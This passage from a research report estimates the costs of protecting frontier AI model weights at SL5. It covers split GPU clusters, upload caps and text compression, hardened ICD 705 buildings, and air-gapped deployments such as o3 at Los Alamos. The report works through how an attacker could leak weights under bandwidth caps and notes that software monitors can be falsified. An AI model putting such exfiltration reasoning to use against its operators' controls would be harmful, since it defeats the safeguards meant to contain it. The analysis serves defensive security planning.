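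Beam's models trained in sandboxes, closed-off environments where a model can run code without doing damage. The sandboxes ran on more than 20 clusters in two clouds and four regions. With an air-gapped network, a developer also could not borrow that kind of capacity and would have to own enough machines for its busiest period. The report does not give the number of machines the sandboxes used, so the cost is unknown.

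A second wall runs between the enclaves and the rest of the SL5 Network, where research experiments take place. Developers can use small experiments to fill the gaps between large runs, but this wall would prevent that whenever the experiments and the free GPUs were on opposite sides. No public record measures the loss. Alibaba's data gives some idea of how much large jobs can be limited when free GPUs are scattered. Li and colleagues counted how many 256-GPU jobs would fit on the fleet's idle H20s, and found room for 15 if a job could spread across network switches but only four if all of its GPUs had to be under the same switch. The loss from the wall should be smaller than this, because a developer would choose where to put it, while idle GPUs are scattered by chance.

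Separating customer traffic from internal research is probably the most expensive split. Customer traffic has to stay outside the air gap, so a developer cannot use the GPUs that serve customers by day for internal research at night. If DeepSeek's 18% held for a developer with half of its GPUs on customer traffic, it would need 9% more GPUs overall.

The developer could reduce this by finding flexible work for the customer cluster. Testing models and generating training data are forms of inference that can wait until night, and at Alibaba nearly all such work ran at low priority. But this helps only with models the developer is willing to keep outside the enclaves, and the results would have to cross the air gap before researchers could use them. Serving customers in several time zones from the same cluster would also flatten the daily peak, unless a rule requires a separate cluster for each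 region.

The draft standard assumes a mostly internal lab, where customer traffic might take up only a tenth of the GPUs. The same 18%, applied to that tenth, would add less than 2% to the fleet.

### Failover and spare parts

Pools also provide backup. A service that has to survive the loss of any one of n equal sites needs spare capacity equal to 1/(n − 1) of its load. That is 33% with four sites and 100% with two. If isolation confined a service to two sites instead of four, its total capacity would have to rise from 1.33 to 2 times the load, an increase of 50%.

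A developer would rarely incur the full 50% overhead. Backup machines can do interruptible work until an emergency, provided that their part of the split cluster has such work. A lab that accepts occasional outages in its internal research, which paying customers would not tolerate, also needs no second site for that research.

The extra spare servers needed after splitting a cluster are a smaller cost. If 1% of a cluster's 10,000 servers are out for repair at any time, the developer needs 100 + 2√100 = 120 spares by the square-root rule with b = 2. Four separate clusters of 2,500 servers need 35 spares each, or 140 in total. The extra 20 servers add only 0.2% to the hardware.

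Slower repairs would require more extra hardware than splitting the cluster. If escorts and inspections at a guarded site doubled repair times, 200 servers would be out of service at once, and a single cluster would need about 228 spares. That would add 1.1% to the hardware, more than five times as much as dividing the cluster into four.

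## Calculations of what limits on outgoing data cost in throughput

A cap on outgoing data only slightly reduces throughput for a lab that uses its best model internally, but a cap tight enough to delay theft by a year would rule out serving the public from the same site. Training inside one facility can continue as before, but training one model across several sites becomes nearly impossible. These conclusions rest mostly on arithmetic, because developers have published very little about the caps they use.

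### How long a theft would take

Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Weights are enormous and text is small. If a data center can physically send out only a little data per day, an attacker who controls every computer inside still needs a long time to copy the weights, while users keep getting answers. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole cap:

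time to leak = size of weights / cap

Suppose a developer wants to ensure that leaking 2 terabytes (TB) of weights would take a year. It can then allow 2,000 / 365 = 5.5 gigabytes (GB) of outgoing data per day, or about 0.5 megabits per second. The size is realistic, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses securing multi-terabyte weights. An attacker could shrink the weights before sending them out, so the cap needs a margin. A fourfold margin would lower it to 1.4 GB per day.

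The cap applies only to outgoing data. Prompts and documents can come in at full speed, subject to any checks an air gap imposes, and models often take in far more data than they output.

Greenblatt also had an economic reason to expect manageable output. A common rule of thumb was to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If developers expected a model to write vastly more text than it was trained on, they would do better to spend more on training a stronger one. The lifetime output of a lab's best model should therefore be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and possibly about the same size.

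DeepSeek's usage figures do not support the more optimistic end of that range. Its service produced 168 billion tokens in one day, which is 336 GB at two bytes per token. Its R1 model has 671 billion parameters, or 671 GB at one byte each. At that rate, the service would send out half the model's size in data every day and about 180 times the model's size in a year.

### Why a public service does not fit

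OpenAI generates 1 TB of text per day, by a rough estimate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2024 that the company was already generating about 100 billion words per day, which is roughly 0.27 TB. A site that sent out 1 TB per day would need a cap about 180 times the one-year cap, and at that rate 2 TB of weights could leak in two days.

The cap would have to be higher still, because it must accommodate the busiest hour. DeepSeek's peak use of servers was 23% above its average. With the same pattern, the 1 TB service would need a cap of at least 1.23 TB per day. An attacker could then finish in about nine days using only the spare capacity, without delaying any answers.

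If the service is spread across 180 sites, each could have a cap of 5.5 GB per day, and copying the weights out through one site would take a year. But each site would hold a full copy of the weights, so an attacker inside all of them could take a different piece from each and finish in two days. The one-year guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot get into many sites at once, and a flaw in software that all the sites share could let them do so.

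The one-year cap is also far below what modern hardware can produce. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the output of DeepSeek-R1 at up to about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate, 72 GPUs would send out 1.4 MB per second, or 124 GB per day, and three GPUs would use up the 5.5 GB in about a day.

### Compressing text before it leaves

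Redwood's proposal makes room under the cap by compressing the text. The developer keeps the strong model in an inner data center and places a weaker model, which it can afford to lose, both inside and outside. The two copies of the weak model then serve as a shared codebook:

1. The strong model writes an answer.
2. The inner copy of the weak model estimates how likely each token was, given the text before it.
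3. An encoder uses few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones. This is called arithmetic coding, and a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits.
4. The outer copy makes the same predictions and uses the bits to recover the exact answer.

A token that the weak model considers 90% likely takes only 0.15 bits, compared with 15–17 bits for a token sent without compression.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations, using Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, as the weak model. This compressed the text to 18% of its original size. Small add-ons trained for ten topics, such as code and business, reduced that to 9%, or to 10% when software had to choose the add-on from the user's prompt alone.

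Rewriting the answer before compressing it saves more space but changes the wording. On competition mathematics problems, Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus, the strong model in their tests, to restate its solution as briefly as possible, then compressed the restatement. The compressed text was 3.9% of the size of the original solution, compared with 7.3% when they compressed the solution directly. Choosing the best of ten rewrites reduced this only to 3.4%.

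In their most extreme method, a weak model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and asks ten yes/no questions about its own solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Only Opus's answers, ten bits in total, have to leave the inner data center, because it can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions. Ten bits is between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full answer from Opus.

The following table applies these results to a service that produces 1 TB of text per day and has 2 TB of weights.

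| Method | Compressed size | Data leaving per day | Time to leak the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1,000 GB | 2 days |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 180 GB | 11 days |
| Mistral-7B with topic add-ons | 9–10% | 90–100 GB | 20–22 days |
| Brief rewriting, then compression | 3.4–3.9% | 34–39 GB | 51–59 days |
| Ten yes/no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 0.6–4 GB | 1.4–9 years |

Only the last method reaches the one-year target, and it does not replace the strong model. Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku alone could not, Haiku solved 23–72% on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones by asking Opus questions. The 72% figure is based on only 12 problems. Much of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work. On short programming tasks, it solved 38% of these problems when Opus answered its questions and 36% when it answered them itself.

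Those tests made the method look better than it is, because Opus could refer to the correct answers. In a more realistic version, Opus relied on its own solution and a judge could end the exchange early. The bits from Opus then added almost nothing, as the average recovery rate, now including problems that Opus could not solve either, was 22.0% with Opus answering and 21.9% with Haiku answering its own questions.

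Compression also takes computing power, but Rinberg and colleagues do not calculate how much. Mistral-7B has to process every conversation twice, once inside the hardened system to compress it and once outside to decompress it. Each pass by a 7-billion-parameter compressor would require roughly 7% as much arithmetic as the strong model if that model used 100 billion parameters per token, or about 70% if it used only 10 billion. The outer copy can run on unhardened machines.

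Each rewrite requires the strong model to generate about 25% more tokens, because the short versions were about a quarter as long as the originals. Ten rewrites would require 250% more tokens and save only another 13% of the outgoing data, so a developer would probably stop at one.

The inner and outer copies must also calculate exactly the same probabilities. Different chips, or even different groupings of requests, can cause tiny numerical differences that garble everything after them. Matching the hardware and software on both sides avoids this but makes machines less interchangeable. The alternative is to send extra correction data. In a test on question-and-answer transcripts, a scheme that tolerates such differences used 0.75 bits per token, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.45.

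These measurements weaken Greenblatt's most optimistic calculation. Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would compress to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues' best lossless result on chatbot conversations was about 1.4 bits per token, which gives 140 TB. Compression using a weak model trained to imitate the strong one should do better. Redwood Research tried this with small models and got below 1 bit per token, but considered 0.1 unlikely without further measures.

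Greenblatt gave the approach about a 25% chance of ensuring, with little overhead, that an attacker would have to break into the building, and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defense even without that guarantee. For a large public service, the second outcome now looks much more likely than the first.

### Slowing a thief or stopping one

Anthropic's use of caps fits that second, weaker goal. In May 2025, it announced that it had begun limiting the rate of outgoing traffic so that its security systems could spot and block unusual bandwidth use. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make theft before detection very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. The accompanying report listed the controls among Anthropic's defenses against non-state attackers, a less demanding goal than SL5.

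A cap can be high if it only has to slow a theft until someone detects it. If a security team could reliably stop a theft within ten hours, a cap of 4.8 TB per day would protect 2 TB of weights. That is almost five times the traffic of the 1 TB service, so users would not notice the cap. Anthropic also reports that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to learn how data flows out of its systems.

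In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to cap the data leaving each Weight Enclave, whatever the software inside does, so that the cap works even if nobody notices a theft of the weights. They don't set a number for the cap, which should depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. Their main condition for success is that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. A developer whose outputs are too large needs other controls.

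The standard offers several ways to meet the condition:

- The enclave can remove a model's reasoning tokens, the working it writes before an answer, and send only the answer.
- It can combine many results into a summary.
- Systems that need large amounts of data can move into the enclave.
- The protected model can write a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the details to weaker models outside.

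Removing the reasoning could greatly reduce the outgoing data with very little extra computation. If reasoning made up four fifths of the 1 TB, the remaining 200 GB would compress to about 20 GB at a ratio of 10%, and the weights would take 100 days to leak. That is still too fast for a one-year target, but SL5 enclaves are meant mainly for internal research, which involves much less outgoing text.

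### Agents, images and logs

AI agents are the most important case for such a lab. Their experiments run outside the enclave, so their commands and code have to cross the boundary. If an agent writes 50 tokens per second around the clock and a fifth of them have to leave, it sends out 1.7 MB per day. A 5.5 GB cap therefore allows about 3,200 agents. Compressing the data to 10% of its size would raise that to 32,000.

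A cap of this size would therefore hardly affect a lab with a few thousand agents, but it would severely restrict one with a million. The larger lab could reduce the traffic by having weaker models write the code, at some loss of quality. It could also run more of the experiments inside the enclave, but all code there has to be tested and signed first, which would slow the research.

Images use up a cap much faster than text does. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests on a small cluster, an image generator handling one request every two seconds sent about 700 kilobytes per second during bursts, or roughly 1.4 megabytes per image. A 500-word answer needs about 1.3 kilobytes, around a thousandth as much. A daily cap of 5.5 gigabytes would allow about 4,000 images or 4 million such answers, even without compressing the text.

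Short videos produced less traffic than images in the same tests because each one took much longer to generate. The traffic from a video service therefore depends on how many GPUs it has and on the size of its files. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping image and video models outside the enclave, if it were willing to risk their theft.

Logs can account for more outgoing data than answers. If 1,000 servers each sent 1 kilobyte of status data per second to an outside monitoring center, the total would be 86 GB per day, about 16 times the cap. The developer would have to keep detailed logs inside and send out only summaries and alerts, so its engineers and security staff would need workstations inside too.

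### Training across sites

Training is far less compatible with a cap, because sites that train one model together have to exchange about as much data as the model contains. In ordinary data-parallel training, they exchange gradients at every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that the gradients for DeepSeek-R1 take up 1.34 TB per step, and assume each step takes around ten seconds. A cap that makes stealing the weights take a year would also make a single gradient exchange take roughly a year.

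Exchanging data less often reduces traffic, but not enough to meet the one-year cap. With DiLoCo, each site trains on its own for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters on two servers, combining the changes every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. For a model with 2 TB to exchange and ten-second steps, the same schedule would require 17 exchanges per day, or 35 TB per day, which is more than 6,000 times the cap.

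One exchange per day would need 2 TB, or about 185 megabits per second. A developer could easily rent a link that fast, but the weights could also leak through it in a day.

The draft standard therefore keeps each Weight Enclave in one facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves, which leaves encrypted disks for larger transfers. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of distant sites doing reinforcement learning together by exchanging gradients on disks once a day. The 2 TB of data would fit on a single disk, but with ten-second steps each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges. The 500-step test is weak evidence that this would work, especially for a much larger model.

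Transport could also leave GPUs idle. If the sites trained for 24 hours and then waited four hours to receive and load the disks, the same training would take 17% longer. The sites could keep training while the disks were in transit, but the changes they combined would then be out of date.

The one-facility rule would forbid training a model across several data centers, which large developers already do. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023. A developer with 50,000 GPUs at each of two sites could still use all of them, but only for separate jobs. Its largest run would have half as many GPUs and take about twice as long. The developer would need little extra hardware if the other site had useful work to do, but the delay could matter a great deal to a company racing competitors.

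The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as one facility. A gigawatt campus can have many buildings, and the draft does not specify whether such a campus qualifies, though it allows enclave traffic to pass between buildings in hardened, alarmed conduits. If a whole campus could hold one enclave, the rule would affect only developers whose largest runs outgrow a campus.

The rule may also change, because Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether several encryptors in a row could protect a long-distance link against a state, and they invite evidence that would settle the question. Better-protected links would keep outsiders from reading the traffic between enclaves, but an attacker inside an enclave could still use them to send weights to another compromised site.

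### Encryptors, rate limiters and taps

The boundary equipment is probably a trivial part of the total. For links between facilities on the wider SL5 Network, the draft requires at least two encryptors in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. Each encryptor must pass the third of four levels of US government validation for cryptographic hardware.

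Two devices in series also fail more often than one. If each works 99.9% of the time, the link works 99.8% of the time. A developer that could not accept the extra interruptions would need a second pair in parallel, bringing the total to four encryptors per link. The draft leaves the design of such backups open.

Separate hardware has to enforce the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a software monitor and limiter would take a few person-weeks to set up and need no new equipment, but they warn that whoever controls the servers could easily falsify its readings. A state that had broken in would have that control. Greenblatt suggests splitting the signal in the outgoing fiber and sending copies to several independent monitors, some built with unusual components in case the standard ones contain a backdoor.

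Devices that copy traffic in this way are called network taps, and one estimate puts the cost of taps at a data center's outer boundary below 0.01% of the data center's total cost. Public prices for suitable encryptors and rate limiters are harder to find, but even a generous allowance of $1 million for boundary equipment would add only 0.02% to the cost of reserving 72,000 B200 GPUs for six months, which is about $4 billion at AWS's government-region price.

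## Building standards and construction costs of physically hardened data centers

Hardening the buildings of a gigawatt AI campus would probably cost several billion dollars. If chips make up 70% of the campus's capital cost, hardening would raise the total by roughly 5–13%. It would raise the yearly cost by only 2–5%, because buildings outlast chips. These estimates are scaled up from office-sized government projects, so they could easily be off by a factor of two. Adding the same protection to a working data center would cost much more, because its GPUs would have to stop during the work.

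### What the draft SL5 standard requires

Commercial standards give developers little guidance on constructing physically hardened data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that they rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals outside classified settings. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) focuses on the computing environment, according to the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

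Thiergart and colleagues borrow from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). It governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms and buildings where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. The draft SL5 standard requires all hardware on the SL5 Network to be in a "Red Zone" built to a suitable subset of the ICD 705 rules.

**Enclosure.** The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier without windows or gaps around the ducts, pipes and cables that pass through it. Data halls don't need windows, but they need far more power and cooling than offices, so they need more and larger openings. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) warns that sound baffles in air ducts create back pressure that can significantly affect the design of the cooling system. Fans that push against this pressure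 use more electricity. If they took an extra 10 megawatts on a gigawatt campus with a fixed power supply, the campus could run about 640 fewer eight-GPU servers, or 1% of the total. Liquid cooling would reduce this problem, since pipes carry heat through much smaller openings than air ducts do.

TEMPEST standards aim to stop equipment from leaking information through radio, electrical or acoustic emissions. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) explains that attackers can learn about a processor's activity from its fans' power use, its sounds or its electromagnetic field. Such leaks threaten small secrets much more than model weights. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about four minutes, while 2 terabytes of weights would take about 500,000 years. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by shielding only the equipment that handles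 its most important keys.

The draft requires radio shielding around the whole Red Zone, power conditioning to keep signals off the electricity supply, and a ban on wireless devices. The Department of Defense's guide describes shielding as a continuous conductive layer across walls, floor, ceiling and doors. Any new pipe or power cable has to pass through this layer, which slows later changes to the hall. This is a drawback for AI data centers, where each generation of chips may need different power and cooling. Power conditioning may be cheaper than expected because, according to the guide, battery-backed power supplies inside the perimeter can make separate power-line filters unnecessary.

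**Racks.** Weight Enclave systems that process protected models also need shielded racks, which are closed metal cabinets. Air, coolant and electricity have to enter through filters or specially shaped openings. Shielded racks probably hold fewer servers in the same floor space and take longer to open for repairs. Network connections are easier because optical fiber without metal parts does not conduct stray electrical signals.

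Every entrance to a Red Zone needs a mantrap, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. Mantraps delay hardware most when the developer is filling the building. A gigawatt campus with four servers per rack has about 16,000 racks. If each rack took ten minutes to pass through a mantrap, moving them all in would take 111 days of continuous work with one entrance, or about two weeks with eight. The developer therefore has to plan several entrances large enough for racks.

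Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone has to travel through hardened, alarmed conduits, even if it is encrypted and stays on campus. The Department of Defense advises its builders to avoid such conduits where possible, because they require inspections, and to keep unencrypted cables inside the protected perimeter instead. This gives AI developers a reason to build one large Red Zone rather than several small ones.

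Two people with the developer's highest clearance must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and they must escort anyone without that clearance. This takes 336 hours of work per week, or about eight full-time jobs, per zone. In one large zone, the technicians on duty could often satisfy the rule themselves, but staffing 50 small zones would take about 420 full-time jobs.

A developer could save staff time by repairing servers in batches, but broken servers would then stay idle longer. If 1% of servers failed each month, an average of 0.5% would be out of service with monthly repair visits and 1.5% with quarterly ones.

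The draft also requires guards to reach an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in open storage, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers. Running servers presumably count as open storage, so a large campus may need several guard posts.

### Details that could change the cost

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Weight Enclaves need separation by rack, room or building. Separate buildings would be the most restrictive, because GPUs in one enclave could not easily be used for work in another. Separation by rack would allow more flexible use of the building but might require thousands of individually protected cabinets.

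They also don't specify how much Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. Suppose a campus needs ten cooling units and one spare, for a total of 11. If five zones each had to have their own cooling, each would need two units and a spare. The campus would then need 15 units, 36% more, to cool the same number of GPUs.

The required strength of the shielding is uncertain too. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) gives a target of at least 40 decibels from 10 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which means letting through no more than one ten-thousandth of a signal's power. In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence issued a memo requiring all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 (Security Industry Association, 2026). The timetable for upgrades became less certain when a memo of May 4, 2026 withdrew the requirement for contractors to plan them,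 according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). Version 1.5.1 of the technical rules remains in force, but existing facilities may have to meet a coming revision.

A large campus might avoid some shielding by keeping attackers at a distance. Under the Department of Defense's rules, facilities on military bases in the United States normally need no TEMPEST measures beyond separating equipment and cables that carry unencrypted secrets from all others. Designers can count the surrounding land as "inspectable space" if spying from it is impractical or the owner has legal authority to find and remove listening devices. A fenced AI campus with guarded parking areas might meet a similar test. The current draft of the SL5 standard requires shielding regardless, though it leaves open how to classify Red Zones for TEMPEST purposes.

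Thiergart and colleagues let a developer's own security chief certify a building, but ask whether this gives enough assurance. Self-certification could save money. Spangler and Adler, in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, argue that government officials apply ICD 705 as a checklist, although the directive allows them to weigh each measure against the risk. They believe this raises costs without reliably improving security. A private developer could use the flexibility they want, but it would also have a financial interest in approving its own building.

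### What secure space costs

Trade sources give broad ranges for the cost of building sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. In *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), the consultancy Plante Moran puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. It attributes part of the cost to labor, because everyone who works on the project must be a US citizen and some need security clearances. Those rules could seriously constrain a campus that needs thousands of builders.

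The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) is more useful, because it separates the added cost of security from the cost of the building. It expresses each addition as a multiple of the cost of an ordinary office. For a US SCIF of 50,000 square feet or more, the construction factors are:

- 0.30 for a facility of this size
- 1.00 if it needs shielding, or 0.30 if it needs only sound protection
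- 0.10 for the availability of labor

Security, including shielding, adds 1.4 times the cost of an office. At the highest threat level, security labor, such as watching the builders, adds another 1.3 times that cost. Together they add 2.7 times the cost of an office to the cost of the building itself.

This guidance expired in 2014, but newer office prices can update it. A Department of Defense cost-estimating guide (2026) uses $503 per square foot in an example, but warns that the figure may not be current. The guide's inflation adjustment to 2027 would add about 12%.

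| Cost item | Factor | Cost per square foot at the $503 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added construction, no shielding | 0.7 | $352 |
| Added construction, with shielding | 1.4 | $704 |
| Added security labor, with shielding, highest threat | 1.3 | $654 |
| Total with shielding, highest threat | 2.7 | $1,358 |

Shielding doubles the added construction cost, so the total depends heavily on how much to shield, which is unresolved. Building in a friendly foreign country with suitable American security staff nearby would raise the total from 2.7 to 4.1 times the cost of an office, mostly because of labor.

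In the Corps's example, a 43,400-square-foot military headquarters includes a 7,500-square-foot SCIF without shielding. The SCIF takes up 17% of the floor area but raises the building's cost by 46%, from $7.0 million to $10.2 million. Security labor accounts for more than half of the increase.

### Scaling up to a gigawatt campus

These records come from buildings far smaller than an AI campus, and size brings only modest savings. Under the Department of Defense's cost-estimating guide, the price per square foot falls by at most 8% for very large buildings. The cost of shielding per square foot also falls little with size, because most of the shielding covers the floor and ceiling. A square room of 7,500 square feet with a 10-foot ceiling needs 2.46 square feet of shielding per square foot of floor, while a square hall of 250,000 square feet with a 30-foot ceiling needs 2.24. Adding a second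 story of the same height inside the same shield would reduce the hall's figure to 1.24.

Other differences could make an AI campus more expensive. The Corps's factors are for offices, which don't need to bring hundreds of megawatts through a shield. A first SL5 campus would also be an unfamiliar design. The Department of Defense adds a contingency of 5% for routine projects and 30% for designs with extremely complex or innovative technology, so moving from the lowest category to the highest raises an estimate by 24%.

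Multiplying the cost per square foot by the protected floor area is more sensible than applying the factors to the full price of a data center. Much of that price pays for electrical and cooling equipment, and more expensive equipment does not make the walls around it more expensive to protect.

Suppose a gigawatt campus has 2 million square feet inside Red Zones, or 500 watts of computing per square foot. At $1,358 per square foot, hardening would cost $2.7 billion. A less dense campus with 5 million square feet inside Red Zones would cost $6.8 billion to harden.

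Lee reports a $2.3 billion investment in an announced 144-megawatt AI data center in Indonesia, or about $16 million per megawatt. If that covers the site, building, power and cooling but not chips, a gigawatt campus at the same rate might cost roughly $16 billion before chips and hardening. Hardening would add 17% to that amount for the dense campus and 43% for the less dense one.

The table shows how hardening affects the cost of the whole project for two possible shares of spending on chips. It assumes that the site and its hardening last 15 years and the chips five, so the yearly cost rises by a smaller percentage than the capital cost. It leaves out interest, electricity and staff.

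| Chips' share of capital cost | Protected floor | Increase in capital cost | Increase in yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 million sq ft | 9% | 4% |
| 50% | 5 million sq ft | 21% | 11% |
| 70% | 2 million sq ft | 5% | 2% |
| 70% | 5 million sq ft | 13% | 5% |

The chip shares in this table are assumptions, and the Indonesian project is only one data point. If its $2.3 billion includes some chips, the site itself costs less and hardening adds a larger percentage to the cost.

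Delay could cost nearly as much as construction. If chips made up 70% of the campus's cost, they would be worth about $37 billion. If they arrived on time but sat unused for three months until the building passed its security inspections, the developer would lose one-twentieth of their five-year life, worth about $1.9 billion. The developer could avoid much of this loss by delaying their delivery, if its supplier allowed that.

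### RAND's inference data center

A developer could also limit the expense by hardening a smaller building that does only one job. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such a facility for running trained models at SL5. The design has three main features:

- Strict partitioning divides the system into separate parts, so that breaking into one does not give an attacker the rest.
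- Data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction, connect some of those parts.
- Engineers use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components and the rules for communication between parts work as specified.

RAND says developers can build these facilities today with proven technologies. In 2024 it held that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but the new claim is much narrower because it covers facilities that only run finished models and do not need to support training or constantly changing research code.

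RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Software that is hard to update could make a hardened data center expensive for a frontier developer, because the facility would miss improvements that made other data centers faster. In Asad and Grunseid's tests of confidential computing, for example, software patches removed most of the slowdown on a single GPU. If an update made unhardened servers 20% faster, the hardened facility would need 20% more hardware to keep up.

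An inference service that uses one-way links (data diodes) needs one link for requests and another for answers. The receiver cannot use the same diode to report that data arrived damaged, so the sender may have to add redundant data or send everything twice, which uses more of the link's capacity. This should matter little for text, since answers are small.

### Retrofitting or designing security in

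Construction would take longer than the six-month activation period that Thiergart and colleagues aim for. Cushman & Wakefield, a property broker, estimates that planning, building and accrediting a SCIF usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) puts accreditation alone at 12 to 18 months. Certification by the developer's own staff could be faster, but the developer would still have to build the shield, mantraps and conduits.

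Stolley and colleagues, who are lawyers, warn that retrofitting an existing space to meet stricter shielding rules may cost more than a complete rebuild. They also note that tenants cannot use the space during the work. An AI data center operator would have to turn off or move the GPUs during that time, just as an office tenant would have to find temporary rooms.

Demolition would be a small part of the cost. The Department of Defense's cost-estimating guide assumes that removing most building components takes half as much labor as installing them, and that labor makes up 35% of the installation cost. Removal therefore adds about 18% to the price of the new work. For electrical systems, the guide assumes that removal takes 80% as much labor as installation, which adds 28%.

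Idle chips would add more to the cost of a retrofit than demolition would. Hardening a 100-megawatt hall with 200,000 square feet of floor, a tenth of the dense campus above, would cost about $270 million during the original construction. Doing so later would add about $25 million for demolition. If the work stopped the GPUs for six months, it would also use up a tenth of their five-year life, worth about $370 million. The retrofit would then cost about $670 million, or 2.5 times as much as including the protection from the start.

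The loss would be far greater for a developer that had to rent replacement servers or could otherwise have rented out its own. At AWS's August 2026 price for reserved B200 servers, six months of the hall's computing would cost $2.8 billion. Retrofitting would then cost about 11 times as much as building in the protection from the start.

Hardening a data center from the start costs $270 million whether or not the developer ever needs SL5, while a developer that waits pays for a retrofit only if the need arises. Early hardening is cheaper on average if the chance of needing SL5 is above about 40%, assuming the only cost of idle chips is their lost useful life. The threshold falls to about 9% if the developer has to replace the idle chips at AWS's price.

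Waiting has some advantages. Both the draft standard and ICD 705 may change, so a developer that builds early might shield a hall to a level that later proves insufficient. A developer that waits could schedule the retrofit for when it replaces its chips, which would shorten the idle period. It could instead build a new hardened site and use the old one for work that needs less protection.

A compromise is to build early only what would be hardest to add later. That probably includes the continuous shell and its shielding, space for mantraps and filters, and routes for protected conduits. The developer could postpone the guards, the alarms and the two-person rule until it activates SL5. It would still spend part of the $270 million, but it would not have to rebuild the walls around working GPUs.

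## Case reports of AI on air-gapped and classified networks

An air gap does little to slow a finished model, but it delays anything that has to be brought in from outside. Recent US government deployments of commercial models took four to nine months, and much of that time probably went to approvals and testing rather than to isolation itself. A frontier developer would face a different problem because its researchers change their code constantly. If each change needs approval, expensive GPUs can sit idle during the wait. The draft SL5 standard reduces this problem by letting most experiments run outside the Weight Enclaves.

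### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, runs an OpenAI model on a supercomputer called Venado. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported on January 30 that OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1 or a related reasoning model there. In May, OpenAI staff and armed guards brought the weights of a newer model, o3, to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had by then moved to a classified network.

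Installation therefore took about four months, and classified use began within seven. Copying and carrying the weights can account for only a few days of that time, since several terabytes fit on a disk. Contracts, approvals and technical preparation presumably took most of the rest.

OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, about a month before the briefcases reached Los Alamos. By the August announcement, GPT-5 had been out for three weeks. Vox's reporter visited in January 2026 and mentions no model newer than o3. If o3 was still the best model on Venado then, the laboratory was five months behind the public.

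Scientists use o3 as a chatbot from their desktop computers. Gary Grider, the head of high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. Venado has 2,560 chips that each combine a CPU and a GPU, and Los Alamos shares the machine with two other weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. A classified site can't rent more GPUs for a busy month, as a company on a public cloud could, so it has to ration the chips it has or wait for a new machine.

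Access may also have spread slowly. Sandia Lab News (2026) reported in February, a year after the announcement, that Sandia was still working toward joining the Venado project. Vox counts Sandia scientists among the users, so some may have had access before the laboratory as a whole did.

The move to the classified network also cut off several unclassified research projects. In its first year, Venado had supported work on new materials, disease treatment and the energy grid. Vox gives the interruption as a major reason for building two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. They were due in summer 2026, but in mid-July the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) still described them as systems the manufacturer would build. Eleven months after the move, the interrupted projects still had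 no dedicated replacement for Venado.

Los Alamos had always planned to move Venado to a classified network, but the move still shows how an air gap prevents pooling. DeepSeek can switch servers from customers to research every night, whereas Venado moved once and its former users had to find other machines.

### Commercial models at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense uses commercial models on both classified and unclassified systems. Its unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, is a useful comparison because it has many of the same approval procedures but no air gap.

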